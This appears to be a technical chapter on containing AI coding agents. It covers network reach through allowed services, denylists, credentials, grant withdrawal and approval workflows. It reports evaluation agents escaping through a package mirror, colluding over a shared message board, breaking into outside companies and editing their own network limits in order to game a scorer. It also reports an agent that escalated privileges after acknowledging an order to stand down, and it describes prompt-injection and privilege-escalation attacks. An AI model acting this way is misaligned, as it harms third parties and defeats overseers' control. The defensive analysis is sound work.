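All these rules restrict only the agent's direct connections. A service the agent contacts may have connections of its own, and an agent that can influence the service may be able to use them. An agent's transitive reach is everything it can affect through those further connections, beyond the services it is allowed to contact.

Suppose the web shop's company doesn't let agents contact the public registry and instead runs a mirror, an internal server that fetches packages and keeps copies. The agent's allowlist has one entry, the mirror. The mirror's machine can contact the public registry, but nobody has restricted its other connections, so it can also contact the rest of the internet and the company's billing server. An arrow means "can send requests to":

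- agent → mirror
- mirror → public registry
- mirror → rest of the internet
- mirror → billing server

Let D be the services the agent may contact directly, and Reach everything it can get to by following arrows. Its transitive reach is

T = Reach \ D = {public registry, rest of the internet, billing server}

If the mirror works as intended, the agent can use these connections only to request a package, but a flaw that lets the agent choose where the mirror sends requests would let it contact anything in T. The allowlist is the same in both cases, so what the agent can reach depends on the security of the mirror, which the people who wrote the allowlist may never have examined.

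Removing the last two arrows leaves only the public registry in T, even if the mirror is flawed. If someone copies the packages in advance and also removes the arrow to the registry, T is empty.

Each extra service an agent can use adds to the risk. Suppose an agent may use five services that can reach the internet, and each has a 5% chance of containing a flaw the agent could exploit. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one service has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The 5% is illustrative. Nobody knows the true probability for a given service, and that probability rises as models get better at finding flaws.

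Shared services can also let agents communicate when neither may contact the other. For example, two agents can communicate through the same mirror if one can leave something there that the other can see. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on how this applies outside testing. Different people's personal agents may share email, chat and documents, and Green argues that these could let a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, spread between the agents.

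### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet through an allowed package service and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

The agents' containers had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents could install packages only through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that Artifactory had internet access for the limited purpose of downloading packages. This setup matches the graph above, with Artifactory as the mirror.

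OpenAI's outbound controls blocked one agent that tried to connect directly to the internet. Agents then exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service to make it send internet requests for them. The rule on direct connections still worked, but it did not limit what the agents could do through the service.

METR, which tests AI systems independently, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to the report, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the package service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They could post messages with only the permissions for installing packages, because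 the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate.

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents also used four accounts on four other outside services, one of them as a relay.

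The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems, where they changed network limits directly. After gaining control of a cluster of machines, they created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

Most of this effort started from broken tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack gained them nothing.

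The evidence is stronger for what the agents did than for why the network limits failed. METR worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, but had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. It did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's planned fixes or the extent of the security breach. Readers depend on OpenAI's account of these, although the security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs.

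An ordinary coding agent is much less likely to behave this way. OpenAI found that using the prompt and harness from its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. That result is preliminary and comes from tests OpenAI designed after the incident. It also covers only how often agents attempt an attack. A company whose package mirror has unrestricted internet access has the same weakness regardless of how often agents try to exploit it.

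### Test environments with an open path

Anthropic and Meta had incidents with similar results in the same year. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes both to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw. The models at Anthropic and Meta could already reach the internet without having to break out of anything.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests.

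The false statement in the prompt made the problem worse by leading Claude to mistake the real systems it found for part of the exercise. In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. It continued even after recognising that the company was real. In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it realised that the system was real.

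In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that machine to go further into the company's systems, although it had never set out to attack the company. An agent that can upload to a public registry can therefore indirectly reach everyone who installs from it.

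A sandbox setup error at Meta let the model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it changed another company's internal systems, according to Mann's sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google has confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, a case Willison also covers. Because Irregular took part in the tests at all three companies, these cases are weaker evidence of how common such errors are than three unrelated tests would be.

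### Closing each kind of route

The team should test for open network paths before the run starts. It can start a container with the same image, account and settings as the agent's, and have a script inside it try to contact an outside machine that the team controls. The script should try the machine's name and numeric address, and also try to reach it through the normal functions of each allowed service. The run should start only if every attempt to reach the machine fails. The script also needs to confirm that the outside machine is working and that an allowed package download succeeds, because a broken test would otherwise look like a closed environment.

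Anthropic acknowledges that checking all the internet paths before its tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. But one initial check is not enough, since a later change to the cloud settings can reopen a path. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to regularly test its isolation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that outside evaluators working inside AI companies also test whether agents can bypass their restrictions.

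A test of this kind would probably not have caught OpenAI's problem, because the agents got out by exploiting flaws that nobody knew about. Patching known flaws also leaves unknown ones open. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the package service, removed a login that the agents shared and blocked the vulnerable functions. It resumed the tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. The lasting remedy for an allowed service is to remove its onward connections, so that an agent that takes over the service can't reach anything beyond it.

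Agents should get packages from a read-only mirror. A separate program, which agents cannot contact, downloads approved packages and copies them to the mirror. The mirror has no internet connection and never fetches anything at an agent's request. To prevent isolated agents from exchanging messages through the mirror, each should get its own copy, or the mirror should store nothing that one agent's requests can change and another can see.

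Teams should also reduce the number of allowed services and prefer simple ones. A server that only returns stored files has far less code to attack than a package service that manages accounts, runs plugins and fetches from other sites. When a service must accept uploads, a proxy can limit where the agent sends them by restricting HTTP methods and URL paths. Anthropic uses a proxy of this kind for Claude Code on the web. It checks that the agent pushes code only to the configured branch and adds the real login token outside the sandbox.

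An agent must not be able to change its own network rules, even after it has taken over a machine. OpenAI has added controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or creating new outbound paths. It now runs high-risk workloads in virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. If each layer had a 5% chance of failing and the two were independent, both would fail 0.25% of the time. But a single flaw in a service they both relied on could defeat both, so the layers need to share as little as possible.

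OpenAI now also bars high-risk workloads from direct and transitive internet access. They may use only a cached web service, and only where a specific workflow needs it.

### The cost to ordinary work

Strict isolation slows people down. OpenAI first blocked all outbound access for its research containers and later removed the package service from them. It reports that its response as a whole came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figures.

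A read-only mirror contains only what someone has copied. If the web shop's repair needs a library version released that morning, the agent has to wait until the copying program runs or a person approves the package. A cached page may be out of date. Decrypting traffic can break programs that identify themselves with their own certificates, so NVIDIA lets administrators switch off decryption for a destination. This also ends the checks on methods and paths there. A team that sets rules for individual programs has to update them whenever it adopts a new tool.

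These burdens are reasonable for a test that asks a model to attack software with its safeguards off, but they would be excessive for most routine programming. OpenAI treats the two differently. Its staff use Codex with an allowlist and approvals, and lower-risk research workloads can get live web access case by case. A small team can still restrict its package mirror to the public registry, which causes little inconvenience because the mirror doesn't need to contact anything else.

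Sometimes the developer can avoid granting the agent network access. The web shop's agent needs a table of tax rates, which the developer can download and save in `shop`. If the rates change often, a scheduled program outside the sandbox can fetch the new ones.

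## Privileged commands, credentials and delegated authority

Sometimes a repair needs more than access to a file or a network address. Suppose the corrected library in `shared` depends on a database program that the developer's machine doesn't have. Installing that program for the whole computer requires administrator rights, and an installer with those rights can also replace other programs or change who may read which files.

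A privileged operation is one that changes which other operations are possible. If S is the agent's scope before the operation and S′ its scope during or after it, the operation is privileged when S′ contains something that S did not:

S′ ⊈ S

Five kinds of privileged operation are common in agents' work:

- An administrator command can change almost any permission on the machine.
- A command that runs outside the sandbox has all the developer's own access while it runs.
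- A system-wide installation puts code where other users and programs will run it.
- A change of role replaces the agent's permissions at a service with a different set.
- A stronger credential, such as an administrator's key in place of a read-only one, makes a service accept requests it would otherwise refuse.

An agent that does any of these without outside approval has widened its own access, even if it never changes a settings file. Developers can often remove the need for these actions. If the developer installs the database in advance or puts it in a container that the tests use, the agent can finish the repair without administrator rights.

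### Lists of forbidden commands

Many teams try to stop dangerous commands with a denylist, a list of what the harness should block. Its authors care about effects, such as the loss of a file, but its entries, like other permission rules, match only a command's wording. Let C(o) be all the command lines on a machine that produce an effect o, and M(L) the command lines that list L matches. The list prevents o only if

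C(o) ⊆ M(L)

C(o) grows whenever someone installs software, and few people know more than a small part of it.

In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) measured how often published lists meet this condition. They collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. Their program, ShellSieve, uses a language model to read the documentation of each command on a standard Linux system and propose ways the command might produce one of seven effects on files, such as reading them, deleting them or changing their owner. ShellSieve then runs each proposal in a sandbox to check whether the effect occurs. A list counts as fragile for an effect if it blocks at least one command that produces the effect but misses another.

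Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists meant to block a given effect were fragile, depending on the effect. The rate was somewhat lower in popular projects for some effects, but it was at least 44% in every group. Chen and Lin also found a gap in a list built into Claude Code's auto mode and reported it to Anthropic.

Longer lists are a poor remedy. A list would need 217 more entries on average to stop every command that can print a file's contents. It would need only 3 more on average to stop every command that can change a file's permissions, so a complete list is possible for some effects, at least until someone installs new software. These figures are minimums, because the model probably missed some commands.

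Authors overlook less familiar commands, but they also seem to leave some off their lists deliberately. A program that can delete files may also do something the project needs every day, so blocking it would stop useful work, while allowing it would let the agent delete files. Commands that could produce several of the seven effects were not blocked by a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could produce only one.

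These lists are "fragile" under Chen and Lin's assumption that an attacker knows the list and controls which commands the agent proposes. That doesn't mean agents regularly get past them, because an agent making an honest mistake will usually pick the familiar command that the list blocks. Chen and Lin also infer what each list's author wanted to prevent from what the list blocks, but someone who banned one deletion command may never have meant to ban deletion altogether. A denylist is therefore still useful against accidents, but less useful against an overeager agent, which may respond to a refusal by trying another command.

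Limiting what a command can do doesn't depend on how the command is worded. If the agent's account has no administrator rights, the same kernel check blocks every command that needs them, including future commands. The limit still won't stop the agent from foolishly deleting files it is allowed to delete. The case for limiting effects rests on how the mechanisms work, not on a direct comparison. Rashidi found that none of the isolation papers in his review had retested its own defense against the kind of search that broke the denylists.

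### Credentials as part of an agent's scope

A credential is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof that the holder may do something. It extends the agent's scope to another machine, where the developer's kernel can't restrict what the agent does. If the web shop agent holds a registry token that can publish packages as well as download them, publishing is within its scope even if the task doesn't require it.

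Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out a further problem with OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one program act on their account at another service. OAuth permissions cover kinds of operation, such as sending email, and not the particular message and recipient a task requires, so the service cannot distinguish the email the user wanted from any other the token permits.

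Three properties make a credential safer for an agent to use.

A token that expires after ten minutes gives a thief at most ten minutes to use it, while a permanent key works until someone notices the theft and cancels it. Expiry does little to stop an agent that misuses the token immediately.

**Binding to a task.** An agent's token should permit only the operations its current task needs. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a vault, a separate program that keeps the real credential. The agent gives the vault a reference to the credential, and the vault either makes the call itself or issues a short-lived token for that single call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a stricter scheme, SUDP, in which the user approves a standardized description of an operation and the credential holder carries out only the matching operation. In either scheme, the agent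 has no permanent key that it could copy into a file or send to an address planted by an attacker.

**Verification by the issuer.** A signed token can list its own permissions, and a service can check the signature without contacting the issuer. But the signature remains valid after the user withdraws permission, so the token may keep working until it expires. The alternative is an opaque handle, a random reference that contains no permissions. The issuer must look up the handle at each use, so a withdrawal takes effect immediately, but the handle doesn't work when the issuer is offline.

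A service also needs to identify who an agent is acting for. If an agent reuses its user's token, the service's log records the agent's actions as the user's. *AI Identity* recommends an on-behalf-of token, which names the user and the agent in separate fields. Sources disagree about how well this works across a chain of agents. *AIP* (2026) states that exchanging one OAuth token for another leaves no record of the original chain, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that the exchange standard has nested fields for recording it. The more serious limitation is that even a complete record doesn't reduce the permissions passed along the chain. *Bounded Agents* argues that each step should narrow those permissions and that the infrastructure should enforce this.

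Even narrow tokens don't control combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing it to a stranger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies two main gaps in the field: enforcement when an agent calls a tool, and limits on such combinations.

### Permission that outlives its subtask

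When the developer gives the agent access to the `shared` folder for a repair, the access often lasts until the session ends, although the agent may need it for only a few minutes. The agent keeps reading new material during the rest of the session, and an instruction planted in that material could lead it to misuse the folder. For *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built PORTICO, a program that withdraws such access when the reason for it ends.

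Before the task starts, someone writes a contract. It lists what the agent can use from the beginning, what it may request, which events end each grant, and what is always forbidden. The web shop's contract might open `shop` from the start, offer `shared` until the tests pass, and forbid the payment settings. PORTICO then sits between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent requests `shared`. PORTICO looks for a matching rule in the contract and gives no weight to the agent's reasons.
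2. If a rule matches, PORTICO creates opaque handles, each tied to one resource, one kind of effect and this particular grant.
3. The agent edits the library through a handle, which PORTICO checks before each operation.
4. PORTICO runs the tests itself. When they pass, it cancels the handles before considering the agent's next call.
5. If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO refuses. The agent may remember the folder's name, but the name alone gives no access.

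The agent can't extend a grant by claiming that it needs more time. Reopening one requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or a new phase of the task. If a grant provided the permission α, V(t) is the set of permissions the agent can use at turn t, and c is the first turn after the grant closes, then

α ∉ V(t) for every t ≥ c

unless a new grant provides it again. This holds only if every tool call goes through PORTICO and its catalogue correctly describes what each call does. When calls run in parallel, PORTICO must also check the handle immediately before the effect, because a call it had already approved could otherwise finish after the grant closed.

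To isolate the effect of withdrawing grants, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never withdrew them. The main model was Qwen3-Coder 30B.

| Test | PORTICO | Same grants, never withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent rereads a file after the grant ends | Allowed in 0 of 10 runs | Allowed in 10 of 10 |
| Scripted write through an old handle | Succeeded in 0 of 6 cases | Succeeded in 6 of 6 |
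| Model receives an instruction to reuse an old handle | Forbidden effect in 0 of 6 cases | Forbidden effect in 6 of 6 |
| Supplementary tasks in real Python projects | 31 of 42 completed | 42 of 42 completed |

The first three rows show that withdrawal works as designed. They can't show how often agents reuse old permissions in ordinary work, because the tests set up the reuse on purpose. Santos-Grueiro likewise says the follow-up tests don't estimate how often an exploit would occur.

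The last row shows the drawback. Some grants closed too early, some contracts offered no way to reopen them, and sometimes the model didn't make a request. On a separate set of controlled tasks that often needed extra access, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 of 185 with a fixed allowlist. With only the starting permissions, they completed 21%. Requesting access on demand therefore let agents complete most of the runs that the starting permissions alone would have blocked. PORTICO also kept every run within the contract, while 8% of the allowlist runs went outside it.

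PORTICO recorded no forbidden effects in its main tests, but the same contract set the limits and defined what counted as a violation, so a badly written contract would have produced the same result. When Santos-Grueiro put a wrong grant into a contract, PORTICO enforced it. He did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one. The effort of writing them may determine whether anyone uses the system for everyday programming.

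Withdrawing a handle also leaves other effects of the permission in place, such as the agent's memory of what it read. Zhou and Zhang add that a delegated agent may keep working after its parent changes plan, and that a message may stay in a queue after the user withdraws approval to send it. A system that withdraws access therefore has to find pending work as well as open handles, and check each operation again when it takes effect.

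### When a limited agent asks a stronger one

Suppose the company that runs the web shop has two agents. The repair agent may write in `shop` and `shared`. The release agent holds the key to the live customer database, because it updates the tables when a new version goes out. The repair agent finds that its new code expects a tax-rate column that the live table lacks. It has no access to the database, so it asks the release agent to add one. Adding columns is part of the release agent's normal work, and it makes the change.

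Every individual check passes, because the repair agent is allowed to send messages and the release agent gave the database a valid key. But nobody with the authority to approve changes to the live database approved this one. That makes the release agent a confused deputy, whether or not the column is a good idea.

If A is the repair agent's set of permissions and B the release agent's, a release agent that accepts every request gives the repair agent a reach of

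A ∪ B

although the repair agent's own settings still list only A. A ceiling shared by a parent and its sub-agents doesn't help, because the release agent has its own separate grant.

One remedy is to let the release agent do only what the requester could do itself, which is A ∩ B. This is safe, but it defeats the purpose of having a release agent. A more practical rule uses G, the set of operations that an entitled person has approved for this task. The release agent's harness allows an operation only if it lies in

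B ∩ G

The request must then include evidence of the approval, and the repair agent must not be able to write that evidence itself. Surapani and colleagues argue more generally that a valid credential shows that an agent can make a call, but the tool's action also needs authority from the right person for that specific task. They treat prompt injection as a variant of this problem, in which a web page with no authority causes the agent to act with the user's authority.

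*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) demonstrates the attack on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. A user installs a web-search agent from an outside source, with hidden instructions to have the front door unlocked before each search. The search agent cannot operate the lock, so it broadcasts a request, and a trusted agent that controls the lock opens the door. A benign search agent can pass on the same request after reading a planted instruction on a web page. Versions of the attack also worked on two other multi-agent systems.

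### Mandatory rules over the flow of information

Ji and colleagues' defense, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every program and neither the program nor its owner can override it. They define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfill the user's request. Because no one knows that minimum in advance, SEAgent looks for suspicious routes by which information reaches a sensitive tool.

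Someone first labels each part of the system. A tool's labels record whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. They also record whether the tool's output is trustworthy and whether that output is personal. Agents are labeled trusted or unverified, and databases are labeled for trust and privacy. In the experiments, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

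While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph. Users, agents, tools and databases are its points, and it adds an arrow whenever information passes from one to another. In the front-door attack, the graph contains this route:

search agent → lock agent → unlock tool

Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its policies. One policy denies any route from an unverified agent to a tool whose sensitivity is above low, however many agents are in between. The search agent is unverified and unlocking a door is highly sensitive, so SEAgent blocks the call even though the lock agent itself has permission to open the door.

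If the web shop's company built both agents itself, it would probably label both as trusted, and this policy would miss the request for a new column. The request would match none of the four policies that Ji and colleagues tested, and SEAgent allows anything that no policy matches. Another policy would catch the request if the repair agent had been acting on text from an untrusted outside source. SEAgent tracks where influence comes from but does not compare how much authority the two agents have. Its designers also assume that agents exceed their permissions only when hostile input prompts them, which excludes overeager actions.

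SEAgent resets the graph with each user request, because a permanent graph would link unrelated tasks and raise false alarms. It clears the agents' working memory at the same time, so that an instruction planted earlier can't stay there after its origin is gone from the graph. A memory component brings back relevant entries and restores their arrows in the graph.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection in tasks such as banking and office work, attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases against an unprotected agent, 0.82% against an earlier defense called IsolateGPT, and none against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, including instructions planted in a database that the agent searches. Without protection, those planted instructions succeeded in 50% to 80% of cases. The paper's introduction also claims a 0% success rate for confused deputy attacks,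 but the only evidence for this is the front-door case, because no large benchmark existed.

SEAgent wrongly blocked only two ordinary single-request tasks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled untrusted. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would remove the false alarms, but it could also let planted text reach the agent, because anyone can edit Wikipedia. With the memory component on, 68.29% of tool calls were correct, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent, and typical response times rose from about 2 seconds to between 3 and 6.

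In longer multi-agent conversations, the policy check took less than 0.006 seconds on average, and the memory component reduced the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) by 32% to 39%. The researchers skipped labelling and enforcement in those runs, so the results don't show how often the policies would interrupt teams of agents doing legitimate work.

### An escalation without an attacker

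*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reports a case that SEAgent's assumption would exclude. It involved a system of six agents that supported a research group at the University of Cincinnati. The main agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had unrestricted shell access. It had recommended installing a developer tool, but an agent that reviewed its work objected, and the head of the group agreed to wait. The reviewing agent then ordered the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the order.

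Six hours later, the head of the group forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked for the day's insights. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The head replied "continué", meaning "go on talking". The agent said it would install the tool "with your approval" and began installing it in the same turn. It tried six times in about seven minutes.

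| Attempt | What it could affect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Install skills for the tool | The project | Stopped at a prompt that needed an answer |
| Repeat without the prompt | The project | Installed 107 skills and overwrote the register of the 17 existing ones |
| Set up a login | An outside account | Failed because a program was missing |
| Install that program | The whole machine | Succeeded |
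| Set up the login again | An outside account | Failed because another component was missing |
| Install the component as administrator | The operating system | Blocked, because the agent had no administrator rights |

The agent treated each failure as a technical fault to fix, and the fixes needed increasingly powerful operations. It never asked whether it had permission to use them. The head noticed and told the agent to stop, which it did. Cuadros and Maiga think further steps would probably have led to credentials the agent did not yet have, for email, calendar and cloud services.

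A single case is enough to disprove a general claim, such as that an agent will obey a prohibition it has acknowledged, but not to show how often agents disobey. The logs recorded nothing comparable in the previous two weeks, but that is a short period and covers only one system. The cause can't be determined from this case either. The thread may have prompted the agent, or it may have revived the earlier recommendation. The agent's standing instructions also conflicted: it was told to ask about anything uncertain and to "be resourceful before asking". Cuadros and Maiga accept that the permissive set-up was probably a necessary condition, and that models' general difficulty with conflicting instructions could explain the rest. Cuadros had built the system and took part in the events, so the paper relies mainly on logs.

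The agent's own explanations are weak evidence. Its first report described the administrator block as a missing dependency that needed a solution. When questioned later, it gave a quite different account of broken rules and persuasive content.

Comparing the two barriers is more informative, because the same agent met both within minutes. The prompt failed because the agent could choose to run the installation without it. The administrator limit held because the agent's account lacked the necessary right and the agent had no way to grant it. A short-lived credential would have made little difference in an episode this brief.

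Cuadros and Maiga recommend that software enforce earlier refusals, that each higher level of privilege require fresh authorization, and that confirmation prompts accept only a token from outside the agent. In the lab's case, a rule in the harness could block the tool's installation until a person removes the rule. The lab immediately responded by updating the agent's configuration with a written "zero tolerance" policy on system changes. The agent acknowledged the policy, as it had earlier acknowledged the order to stand down.

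## Who decides on a request for more access

In the Cincinnati case, the main agent in effect approved its own request to install a tool. A harness can prevent this by having a fixed rule, a person or another model decide each request for more access.

### What makes a decision separate

Someone or something other than the agent requesting more access must decide whether to grant it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains why Codex can pass such requests to a second agent. OpenAI optimizes the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. The second agent only has to judge the request, and OpenAI can test and improve it separately. The two agents may still make the same mistake if they run on similar models.

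The decider also needs information that the agent can't falsify. The web shop agent may wrongly believe that `shared` is a private copy, and a request based on that mistake would mislead anyone who relied on it. The harness can instead resolve the path and quote the developer's original message. The agent's stated reason is still useful, because it may be the only explanation of why the task needs the access, but the decider should treat it as unverified.

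*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that a person's approval does not constrain an agent that can use the approval channel itself, and the paper requires a trusted entity outside the agent's control. For a write to `shared`, a dialog in the harness may be enough if the sandbox prevents the agent from accessing the harness. For the live customer database, the database service could request confirmation on a separate device that the agent cannot reach.

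As with the rest of the policy, the harness must store the resulting grant where the agent can't write. The same applies to the setting that determines who decides. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a project's settings file selects the mode that skips permission checks, the session starts with manual approval instead. A project file that selects auto mode, in which the classifier reviews actions, also has no effect, although auto mode is now the default.

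### One request, from refusal to expiry

Suppose the kernel has refused the web shop agent's write to `shared`, and the agent asks the harness for access to the whole folder. The developer allows less than that. The harness might keep an entry like this one:

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The file `tax.py` in `shared`, with its path resolved | Harness |
| Operation | Change the contents, but not delete or rename the file | Developer, who narrowed the request |
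| Reason | The library rounds tax the wrong way, so the test fails | Agent |
| Duration | Until the tests pass, and at most 30 minutes | Developer |
| Verdict | Allow | Developer |
| Record | The request, the verdict, who decided and when | Harness |
| Expiry | The tests passed after 12 minutes, and the harness removed the grant | Harness |

The developer knows that three other projects use the library, so the grant covers only one file. The harness adds the file to a list it keeps outside `shop` and reruns the failed command with the new limits. Everything else in `shared` stays read-only.

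The harness then runs the tests itself, as PORTICO does. When they pass, it removes the file from the list, so the next command starts without access to it. A command that is still running may have the file open, so the harness should stop that command before it records the grant as closed.

Two limits on the grant's duration are better than one. The grant ends when the tests pass, because it is no longer needed, or after 30 minutes if they still haven't passed. Existing products usually offer coarser choices. OpenAI lets Codex users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Approving once is safer but leads to more prompts, while approving for the session also covers later requests whose reasons nobody has read.

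An approval should apply only to the entry the developer saw. If the agent later tries to change a second file in `shared`, the harness has to treat that as a new request, no matter how similar the reason is.

### Rules that an administrator fixes in advance

An administrator's rule produces the same result for the same request every time, and argument can't change it. It also applies when no one is available to answer a prompt. OpenAI sets requirements for its own staff that they cannot override. One limits Codex to read-only and workspace-write modes, so an employee can't turn off the sandbox to finish a job faster.

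Rules can also grant access. OpenAI lets the agents its staff use run certain commands outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that display a proposed code change without altering it. Anyone can read these rules beforehand to see what they permit.

But a rule can't account for anything its author left out. A rule that denies every write to `shared` also denies the repair, and the developer then has to find an administrator, who may know nothing about the web shop. If this happens often, the administrator will probably loosen the rule for everyone. Fixed rules are therefore most useful where the answer shouldn't depend on the task. They can set the maximum access an agent can be granted and protect the agent's limits from changes, which almost no repair requires.

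Anthropic describes some actions as "hard denies", which Claude Code's classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. Sending secrets to an outside address is one of them, and organisations can add their own. The classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category, so a hard deny is less certain to block an action than a rule that the harness checks in ordinary code.

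### People and the prompts they stop reading

The developer knows things that aren't written in any rule, such as which projects depend on `shared` and whether a colleague is editing it today. People also decide what the task is, so they can change what it includes. They would be the best judges of most requests if they read each one carefully.

There is good evidence that users don't review permission prompts carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most prompts probably concern safe commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. The stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem willing to refuse when the decision is about the direction of the work.

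Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the test software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers blocked the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%).

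The testers did worse as the session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only some of the misses, because even fresh testers missed about five in six. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped it, so developers might be more careful on real projects, though the study doesn't show how much more.

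Frequent prompts also lead people to grant permissions that never expire. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. In 5% of cases the rule allowed every shell command, and another 43% of users had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed any command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox.

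These users haven't broken the rule against agents widening their own access, because a person made each decision. But a user who clicks impatiently can give the agent more access at once than it would have requested in a month. Adding more prompts therefore takes more of users' time and may also leave a team with looser limits.

### Auto-review in Codex

A reviewing model can answer the hundredth request as attentively as the first. In Codex, auto-review sends requests that would otherwise go to the user to a second agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the procedure, which would run like this in the web shop:

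1. The agent works inside its sandbox. Edits in `shop` need no approval, so nothing reviews them.
2. The agent asks to write in `shared`, which is outside the sandbox, and Codex passes the exact request to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer receives a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and their results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can make read-only checks of its own, though it rarely does.
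4. The reviewer weighs the request against the user's intent and a written security policy, then returns a verdict with a reason.
5. If it approves, the action runs. If it refuses, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to seek the same result by another route. The agent must find a materially safer way or ask the user.
6. After three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in one turn, Codex stops the turn.

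OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", and the sandbox's settings do stay the same. But an approved action runs beyond the sandbox's limits, so a mistaken approval by the reviewer does as much damage as one by the developer.

The user can approve a refused action by choosing it from a list. The approval covers one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and takes the user's approval into account, but it can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

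Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and asked the user in three. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times.

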